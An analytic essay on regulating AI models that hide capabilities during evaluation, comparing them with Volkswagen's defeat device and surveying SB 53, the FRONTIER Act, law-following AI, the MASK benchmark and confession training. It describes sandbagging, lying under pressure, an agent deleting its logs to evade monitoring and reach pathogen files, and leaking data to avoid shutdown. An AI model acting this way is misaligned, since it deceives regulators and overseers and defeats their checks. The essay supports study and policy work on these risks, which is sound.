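The criminal case against Volkswagen focused on people. In March 2017 the company pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice, importing cars by means of false statements, and conspiring to defraud the government and American customers and to violate the Clean Air Act. The obstruction charge concerned employees who had destroyed documents after learning that an investigation was coming. Volkswagen paid a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. A judge sentenced Oliver Schmidt, a manager who had misled regulators, to seven years in prison, and James Liang, an engineer who had helped develop the software, to forty months.

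Prosecutors needed emails, meetings and false explanations as well as the software to prove the crimes, while the EPA could show that the cars were illegal by measuring their exhaust and examining their software. An AI regulator could likewise ban models that behave very differently in tests than in use, without having to prove why they do so.

Suppose evaluators give the model twelve obvious tests and many others disguised as ordinary use. It gives substantial help in 30% of the disguised tests but in none of the obvious ones. If it had the same 30% chance of giving substantial help in each obvious test, it would fail to do so in all twelve only about 1.4% of the time. The regulator would have good reason to distrust the twelve results, but it would still need to check that the obvious tests were not harder than the disguised ones.

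### Where the comparison with Volkswagen fails

Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software on purpose. When some cars developed faults, engineers suspected that the software was leaving the cars in test mode on the road, which put extra strain on the exhaust system. They kept the software and improved it, using the position of the steering wheel to recognize a test more reliably. The running case involves no equivalent decision, because a model's behavior emerges in training. Gervais and Nay repeat the AI executive Dario Amodei's remark that such systems are "grown more than they are built".

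Because of this difference, a prosecution modeled on the 2017 case would fail unless someone lied after discovering the behavior. The difference matters less for a rule about behavior, because a model is just as dangerous if nobody planned what it does. But the wording of the car rule would need to change, since a learned tendency to react to test questions may not be an "element of design", and the developer cannot point to a separate component that senses anything. An AI rule should refer to differences in what the model does.

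The duty to list hidden controls is also hard to apply to AI developers. Volkswagen could have listed its software in the application because its engineers knew about it. A developer can list only the test recognition it has found, so it should also describe how it searched. Removing the behavior is also harder than deleting a switch from a car's software, because the developer may have to retrain the whole model and test it again, with no guarantee that the behavior is gone.

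Measurement is also harder. An inspector can compare grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, but "substantial help" has no such unit. Inspectors can observe ordinary driving before a new car goes on sale, but an unreleased model has no ordinary users, so evaluators have to imitate them, and a sufficiently capable model may recognize the imitation. The regulator also needs an exception for harmless differences in behavior, since a model that refuses a dangerous request because the wording sounds dangerous has not hidden anything.

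The comparison is most useful when it separates developers by what they knew.

| What the AI developer did | Closest part of the Volkswagen case | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Trained the model to fail tests | Engineers wrote the software | Criminal charges against those who used it to mislead officials |
| Found the behavior and called it a technical fault | Employees gave false explanations in 2014 and 2015 | A false-statement charge |
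| Saw warning signs and did not check | None | A civil fine for unreasonable conduct |
| Could not have found it by any known method | None | No fine, but a power to suspend the model |

An AI rule should depart from the Clean Air Act in the case shown in the last row. Strict liability is easier to defend for a carmaker that designed every part of the emission controls than for an AI developer. Fining a careful developer for behavior nobody could have detected would not make the developer more careful, and might discourage it from reporting the behavior when it appeared. Suspending the model is still reasonable, because the public needs protection even if the developer did nothing wrong.

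### When the deception becomes a reportable incident

California already requires developers to report some deception by their own models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", one of which is a frontier model using "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". The deception counts only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and occurs outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

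The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, uses almost identical words. In both texts, the model's conduct triggers the duty to report, even if the developer did nothing wrong and nobody was hurt. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that late changes to SB 53 limited certain kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm, but the deception clause has no such condition.

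The clause's terms "deceptive techniques" and "to subvert" both suggest a purpose, so a developer could argue that its model was merely confused by the test wording. The behaviorist meaning of "deceive" would help a regulator answer that argument. Legislators could remove the argument by defining deception as a pattern of behavior that causes people to misjudge what the model can do or has done.

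The clause most clearly covers a case in which an AI agent working inside the company deletes records of its own actions to avoid detection by the monitoring software, then uses the delay to reach restricted files on pathogens. The running case is harder. The exclusion for specially designed evaluations should not apply, because the twelve tests were meant to draw out help with a hazardous task, not deception. The hidden capability also probably increases catastrophic risk. But it is unclear whether a capability test is part of the developer's "controls or monitoring". A developer could say that those words cover supervision of a model in use, not a test run before release.

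If the clause applies, the company has to report the incident after discovering it, even though its original report was honest. That makes California's rule useful where Section 1001 is not. But the incident report can be brief. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), a law firm's summary, it must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. The developer does not have to attach logs or keep the version of the model that misled its staff.

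SB 53's whistleblower protection may help if managers decide not to report. The definitions in the California Legislature's *Labor Code section 1107* repeat the deception clause for a wider class of models, including those trained with less computation than a frontier model.

### Deception that the clauses leave out

The most obvious omission is deception of outside evaluators. Suppose the developer knows from its own experiments that the model can help with the task, but the model gives a government institute only useless answers. The model has not deceived "the frontier developer", so the deception clause does not apply and the developer has no duty under it to warn the institute, though staying silent might break another rule.

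This is especially odd in the FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest developers to hire licensed outside verifiers. The bill's regulations would have to provide for revoking a verifier's license if models it had verified turned out not to be adequately safe. The verifier could keep its license by showing that it had found the weakness and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. A verifier fooled by a model could not show this, so it could lose its license because of the model's deception, even though the deception clause would not require the developer to report that deception.

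Congress could fix this by adding "or any person evaluating the model" after "frontier developer". That wording would cover a private auditor, an official testing institute and a university team with permission to test. California could make the same change. Its law already lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, so an evaluator that later learned it had been misled could file a report, but only if the event met the definition of such an incident.

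The exclusion for specially designed tests is easier to defend. Researchers sometimes give a model a goal, a reason to lie and an opportunity to do so, to see what it does. If developers had to report every experiment in which the model lied, officials would receive many reports about situations that researchers had arranged, and the developers who look hardest for deception would have a reason to stop testing for it.

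The exclusion should depend on where the deception happened, not on how the developer discovered it. Suppose engineers use a special test to show that the model recognizes evaluations, and then realize that it had also recognized the twelve ordinary tests. The exclusion covers only its behavior in the special test. The text supports this reading, although a company that wanted to avoid a report might argue that it discovered everything in an excluded test. Legislators could settle the point in one sentence.

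Serious results from special tests still need to reach the regulator. California's law partly provides for this. A large developer's published framework must address the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight, so the periodic summaries on internal use may mention such results. The FRONTIER Act's list of framework contents does not specifically include that risk.

Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, has a broader exclusion. It would cover incidents only if they happened outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The twelve tests are structured testing, so the bill would exclude whatever the model did in them, even though nobody had designed them to provoke deception. The article adds that the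 break-in at Hugging Face also began in a structured test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. The exclusion could therefore leave out some of the events the bill was written to address.

The definitions of catastrophic risk in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act also omit lying to officials and obstructing an investigation. Both cover conduct by a largely unsupervised model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft, including theft by false pretense, if a human had committed it. This wording avoids the question of whether software can commit a crime. Adding lying to officials and obstruction to the definition of an incident, with a requirement that the falsehood be material, would let a regulator act on a model's false answers without deciding what the model knew.

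### The Beijing red line

A statement produced in Beijing in March 2024 had already proposed wording that covers regulators. It came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western experts, and its signatories included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell. They proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, including unauthorized self-copying, helping to build weapons of mass destruction, and carrying out serious cyberattacks on its own.

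Under the last red line, on deception, no AI system "should be able to consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" its "likelihood or capability to cross any of the preceding red lines". The statement is not law, but its wording differs from the incident clauses in ways that matter to legislators.

| What the model does | Reportable under the SB 53 and FRONTIER Act deception clauses? | Covered by the Beijing red line? |
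|---|---|---|
| Hides help with a biological weapon in the developer's ordinary tests | Arguably | Yes, if it can do so consistently |
| Hides the same ability from a regulator, but not from the developer | No | Yes, if it can do so consistently |
| Deceives its developer in a test designed to make it lie | No | Possibly, as evidence of what it is able to do |
| Gives a customer a false delivery date | No | No |

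The red line does not mention intent. It depends on whether the system can cause a misunderstanding, much as the defeat-device rule depends on what a car does to its emission controls. The word "consistently" excludes a single chance failure. That is sensible for a ban on building a system but too demanding for a duty to report, because a regulator would want to hear about the first serious case.

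The phrase "able to" is the hardest part to enforce. A developer can show that its model fooled nobody in a hundred disguised tests, but not that it could never do so. A model that could consistently fool its evaluators would probably also pass a test meant to detect that ability. A workable rule would require developers to search for the ability by specified methods and to let outside evaluators repeat the search with the same access, and would forbid release if either search finds it.

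## Honesty rules built into AI systems

Suppose the developer has an AI agent write its report, and the agent can open all twelve test logs and send documents to the regulator. A manager reads the draft, which describes the twelfth result, and tells the agent to replace that passage with "testing found no such capability" and file the report. A human employee who complied would risk up to five years in prison under Section 1001, and might refuse for that reason. The agent faces no such penalty, so what it does depends largely on how its developer trained it.

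The manager still commits a crime if she knows about the twelfth test. But a false report used to require several people to cooperate, and any of them could refuse, keep a copy or call the regulator. An obedient AI agent removes that safeguard. For the system itself, "punish the lie separately" would mean a rule against false statements that holds for every task, no matter how much a lie would help.

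### An agent that refuses to file the report

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the law should require developers to design AI agents that refuse illegal orders from their users, at least where the stakes are high. It contrasts such an agent with an "AI henchman", which is just as loyal but breaks the law whenever that serves its user and the risk of detection is low enough. A henchman would make an investigator's work much harder. It could fabricate or destroy evidence, its user might be able to erase its memory, and it would have no reason to trade testimony for a lighter sentence, as human accomplices often do.

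*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) points out that the proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues rests on ordinary agency law. A human agent has no duty to obey an unlawful order and is personally liable for obeying one. O'Keefe and colleagues would extend this duty to software without making it a legal person, so an AI agent could have duties but no rights. They write that we don't blame a knife for a stabbing, but if a knife could perceive that it was about to be used for murder and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

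Under the proposal, the agent would check whether the new sentence in the report is false, could affect the regulator's decision, and is going to an official. If all three are true, the agent would decline to file the sentence, tell the manager why, and perhaps offer an accurate one instead. It would not have to warn the regulator, because Section 1001 bans lies but does not itself require anyone to volunteer information. The manager could still type the sentence and file the report herself. The refusal would still be useful, because it would leave a record that the agent had told her the sentence was false, and she could hardly claim later that she had not known.

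Section 1001 covers only knowingly false statements, which again raises the question of whether an AI can have the required mental state. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several solutions. A court could treat an agent as knowing whatever information its input contained, so an agent that had opened the twelfth log would count as knowing the result. A court could also consult the agent's written reasoning. Or the law could drop the mental element for AI agents and apply a test of whether a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm. That last option is easier to accept in a design rule than in a criminal law for people, because a mistake under a design rule usually leads to an unnecessary refusal rather than imprisonment.

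Refusing is harder when the manager disputes the facts. She may say that a software fault produced the twelfth result, and the agent may have no way to check. An agent that refused whenever it had doubts would be useless, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that agents may need to take some legal risk. The agent could avoid the dilemma by reporting the result and adding that the testing team attributes it to a software fault. That statement is accurate if the team does say so, and the regulator can see from it what to check.

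The broader field is called legal alignment. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo et al., 2026) describes one branch of it as designing AI systems to follow the rules that would bind a human in the same position, whether or not those rules apply to software. Designers must first choose whose law to use, since the developer, the servers and the people affected may be in different countries. Much of this is unsettled, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), which covers an August 2025 meeting of more than forty scholars, does not try to state a consensus.

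Which country's law an AI system follows matters more for half-truths than for plain lies to officials, which most legal systems punish in some form. After *Bronston* and *Thompson*, an agent that followed only American false-statement law could write "eleven of twelve runs found no such capability" without mentioning the other one. Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a "lower bound" that other safeguards should supplement, and that bound is quite low for honesty.

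### What developers' published rules require

Some developers already set a higher standard in documents describing how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, does not include honesty in its short list of absolute rules, but it says that honesty comes close and that Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with. This standard rules out white lies and false impressions created through technically true statements or selective framing. Bronston's answer about his company's Swiss account would violate it. Claude may openly decline to answer, and it should volunteer useful information unless there is a good reason not to.

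OpenAI's Model Spec ranks its rules by who may override them. In the 2025 editions, the rule against lying covers untrue statements and deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. This rule is a default, so a business that builds a product on the model can, for example, give it a persona, and a user can ask it to play a liar in a story. The rule that the model must comply with the law ranks higher, and neither businesses nor users can override it. O'Keefe and colleagues quote its ban on "directly taking illegal actions".

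This ranking matters to a regulator, who is usually not the user. The Model Spec's rule against lying is mainly about users, so when the agent writes to an official, its honesty depends mostly on the rule about obeying the law. That rule is firm, but it covers only what the law forbids.

| What the agent does | Section 1001, if a human did it | Anthropic's constitution (2026) | OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) |
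|---|---|---|---|
| Knowingly tells the regulator a material falsehood | A crime | Ruled out in nearly every case | Ruled out as an illegal act |
| Misleads with true statements | Probably not a crime | Ruled out in nearly every case | Ruled out toward users by default |
| Tells a white lie about something trivial | Not a crime | Ruled out in nearly every case | Ruled out toward users by default |
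| Leaves out an important fact | A crime only if there was a duty to disclose it and the speaker concealed it by a trick or scheme | Allowed for a good reason, if it does not deceive | Ruled out toward users by default |
| Plays a liar in a game | Not a crime | Allowed | Allowed |

Both documents are stricter than the criminal law in the middle rows, which makes sense because no one goes to prison for breaking their rules. The worry that a ban on half-truths would frighten honest witnesses into silence also applies less to AI models, although a model trained too strictly might add so many caveats that its answers are hard to find.

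It is harder to determine whose statement the report is. Anthropic's honesty rule covers what Claude sincerely asserts, and if the agent drafts the false sentence and the manager signs it, the assertion is arguably hers. The constitution addresses this elsewhere, where its standards of a good professional include not deceiving third parties on behalf of the people Claude works for. Criminal law also punishes a head of testing who gives a false result to an unsuspecting signer. An AI candor rule should likewise cover text that an agent prepares for someone else to submit.

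Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should train AI systems to be competent within limits set by accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and should not let a system trade honesty for results. A system that made this trade would learn to lie for people's own good, for instance by exaggerating how well a treatment works so that patients keep taking it. If honesty is a limit, the system may not lie, however much good the lie would do, but it can always refuse the task.

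They admit that no commercial product can meet this standard perfectly. As a compromise, they allow a model to write a persuasive sales pitch but not to invent a customer's testimonial. By the same reasoning, the agent could present the developer's best case to the regulator, including every reason to doubt the twelfth result, but could not delete that result.

Honesty can also conflict with obeying the law. Suppose a secrecy order forbids the developer to mention the twelfth test. Kazeev and Phan would let the agent omit only what the order requires and, if the order permits, disclose that a legal restriction affected the report. They treat an order to state falsely that no test found the capability as different in kind. An agent can sometimes avoid making the false statement by declining to discuss the subject. If the law requires it to speak, the developer has to obey or leave the country's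 market. Requiring an agent to follow the law is therefore a poor substitute for requiring it to be honest, especially under a government that lies.

### Measuring lies against the model's own beliefs

A published rule doesn't show how a model behaves, and honesty is harder to test than accuracy. Evaluators who only compare a model's answers with the facts cannot tell a lie from a mistake. Richard Ren and colleagues tried to separate the two in *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which treats a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's own belief. "Belief" here means only the answer the model gives consistently when nothing in the conversation pushes it toward another.

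In the test, the researchers put the model in a situation that rewards a false answer, ask it about the same fact in neutral conversations, and compare the answers. In one example, the model works for the publicists of the Fyre Festival, a fraudulent music event, and a user asks whether the festival cheated its customers. The researchers count a lie if the model says no but calls the festival a fraud in the neutral conversations. Larger models knew more facts but were not more honest, and many of the leading models of early 2025 lied often under pressure.

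This is close to the test for perjury, which also depends on what the speaker believes. MASK is even closer to Section 1623's rule on contradictory testimony. Its weakness is that a model may reach a different conclusion in each conversation without lying in either, which corresponds to the rule's defense for witnesses who sincerely changed their minds.

*Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into a specification for software engineers. It defines an "honesty bug" as an explicit claim that conflicts with the system's own judgment at the time, in a setting that requires faithful reporting. For a claim p, let J be 1 if the system judges p true and 0 if it judges p false, and let Y be 1 if its output affirms p and 0 if it denies p. The system has an honesty bug if faithful reporting is required and J ≠ Y for at least one claim.

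If an agent judges that a test failed (J = 0) but reports that it passed (Y = 1), it has an honesty bug. If it invents a scientific reference but judges the reference to be real, both values are 1 and it has made an honest mistake. A model that lies in a party game about werewolves has no honesty bug either, because the game does not require faithful reporting.

The definition is broader than Section 1001 because it covers true statements that the agent believes are false. Suppose the agent misreads the twelfth log, judges that the model gave substantial help, and reports under pressure that it gave none. If the model in fact gave none, nobody could be convicted of a false statement for that report, but the agent still has an honesty bug. An evaluator should care about that case, since the next such report may be false. The definition is also narrower than Section 1001 because it excludes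 omissions and implied claims. An agent could report that "eleven of twelve runs found no such capability" and be as evasive as Bronston without having an honesty bug.

The largest practical difficulty is determining what the system judged. The most direct evidence is the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Xiao and colleagues accept only the original text because a later summary or explanation may not match it, but some companies do not release the original. Even the original can be incomplete. In one case they cite, a model tried to upload data to an outside site after its written reasoning described answering without tools. When the evidence is missing, they would record the result as inconclusive rather than as a pass.

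MASK can also fail to detect a lie when a model gives the same false answer everywhere. If the model in the running case answers that it cannot help with the pathogen both under pressure and in the neutral conversation, its answers match and it appears to honestly lack the knowledge. Evaluators would need other evidence of what it can do, such as the disguised tests that would have exposed its two modes of behavior.

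### Confessing without a penalty

Training a model to be honest is difficult when a single score rewards both results and honesty. Suppose a model earns 10 points for claiming to have finished a task, earns nothing for admitting failure, and loses 15 points if a grader catches it in a false claim. If the grader catches half of the false claims, a model that fails the task earns an average of 2.5 points by lying, which is more than it earns by admitting failure.

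In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, published in December 2025, Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a "confession" after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the model was supposed to follow, whether it followed each one, and any points of uncertainty. Another AI model grades the confession only for honesty. The confession does not affect the main answer's score, so the model is not penalized for admitting misconduct.

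This design simplifies the deterrence condition from the discussion of penalties. The sanction for the breach, S, drops out because it is the same whether or not the model confesses. Let L be the penalty for a false confession, q the chance that the grader catches one, and e the chance that it mistakes an honest confession for a false one. The expected penalty is qL for a false confession and eL for an honest one, so honesty carries the lower expected penalty whenever q is greater than e. Raising L does not change this condition, so a larger penalty cannot make up for a grader that is no better than chance.

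The researchers tested the model in situations designed to make it misbehave, such as tasks it could appear to complete by cheating. On average, it broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. Because that figure is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, it can understate how often the model concealed misconduct. If a model misbehaved in 20% of cases, 4.4% would mean that it concealed more than a fifth of its misconduct. The researchers also found that training made the confessions only modestly more honest, since the model often confessed when asked even without it.

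In one of OpenAI's examples, which is close to the running case, a model that had been given a reason to do badly on a test deliberately answered some questions wrongly, then admitted it in its confession. Evaluators could ask for a confession after each of the twelve tests and look more closely at any test in which the model reported holding back. But the researchers found that many failures to confess came from confusion rather than concealment. A model that reacts to a test's wording, with no sign of this in its reasoning, might sincerely report that it had done its best.

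The closest equivalent in American law to how OpenAI grades a model's confession is witness immunity. An immunized witness is not punished for the underlying offense, but she can still be punished for lying in her testimony. The recantation defense is narrower, because it covers only the perjury.

Unlike offenders who report themselves under Kaplow and Shavell's scheme, a model that confesses keeps any reward its misconduct earned. In a follow-up post in January 2026, OpenAI researchers compared confessions to an anonymous tip line that pays offenders for turning themselves in and lets them keep the proceeds of the crime. No government could run such a tip line, because people would commit crimes in order to report them. Kaplow and Shavell's scheme still penalizes offenders who report themselves for this reason. In training, the ordinary grader still penalizes any misconduct it detects in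 the main answer, so the confession neither reduces deterrence nor adds to it. OpenAI presents confessions as a way to expose misconduct, not to prevent it.

A human witness has to trust a promise of immunity, which a court will enforce if necessary, but a model needs no such promise as long as its training scores the confession separately from the main answer. A developer that lowered the main answer's score whenever the model confessed would destroy the separation on which the method depends. Cundy and Gleave found in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) that penalizing the lies a detector catches during training can make a model either more honest or better at concealing its lies.

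From a regulator's point of view, the immunity also protects the wrong party. The model loses nothing by admitting that it failed a test on purpose, but its developer may lose $50 million if the admission delays a release, and so has a reason never to ask for a confession. A legislator who wanted to use the method would therefore have to require confessions in safety tests and make developers keep them with the logs. Companies have no privilege against self-incrimination in the United States, so American developers could not withhold the confessions on that ground.

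### What takes the place of punishment

An obvious objection to a separate rule against lying for AI systems is that nobody can punish them for breaking it. A model has no money to pay a fine and cannot be imprisoned. Threats work on people because they can imagine prison and want to avoid it, and a rule without a penalty may seem to be only advice.

O'Keefe and colleagues answer that punishment is only one way to make someone follow a rule. A speed bump slows drivers without the threat of a fine. Companies and governments are artificial too, and the law both shapes how they are built and penalizes what they do. It can dissolve a company that repeatedly breaks the law and bar certain offenders from running one. A developer can likewise train an agent to refuse to make false statements, and a regulator can restrict what the agent may do or take it out of service.

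These measures serve some purposes of punishment better than others. Training serves as a deterrent by making lies less likely. Restriction takes the place of prison. For example, if an agent has lied in one report, the regulator can require a person to check each later report before accepting it. Withdrawal removes every copy of the agent from use. None of these measures gives victims the satisfaction of seeing a liar punished, but under the enforcement argument, the reason to punish lies is to protect investigations, and prevention does that better.

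When a regulator suspends a model, the suspension also deters the developer, which loses revenue and so has a reason to train the next model more carefully. Sanctions on the system should therefore add to the developer's liability rather than replace it.

There is some evidence that training on written principles changes a model's behavior. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, had a Claude model write about 18,000 documents illustrating the principles in Anthropic's constitution, then used them to train small add-ons for other companies' models. In simulated office tasks where a model could leak embarrassing information to reach its goal or avoid being shut down, the add-ons almost eliminated the leaks and worked better than telling the model to follow a summary of the constitution. But the models were small, the add-ons also made them refuse more harmless requests, and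 the tests covered misconduct in general, not honesty toward officials.

The case for prevention is strongest where ordinary liability fails. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner could sue a human warden. If an AI agent had forged the note as warden, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the agent is not a legal person, the medical staff were deceived and the state may be immune. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) therefore want officials to verify that an agent will obey the law "even when instructed not to" before they give it government power. A regulator could set the same condition for any agent a developer uses to prepare safety reports.

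This reply is weak because the developer controls the training. A company that wanted to deceive its regulator could train an agent to be honest with everybody else. Outside evaluators would have to check by giving the agent realistic tasks in which a manager tells it to mislead an official. If it refused in all 300 independent trials, they could be about 95% confident that it would obey such an instruction less than 1% of the time. A rate just under 1% would still allow up to 100 false statements a year from an agent that received 10,000 such instructions, and the estimate applies only to situations like those in the trials. The evaluators should also request half-truths, because an agent that always refuses to write "testing found no such capability" may still agree to write "eleven of twelve runs found no such capability".
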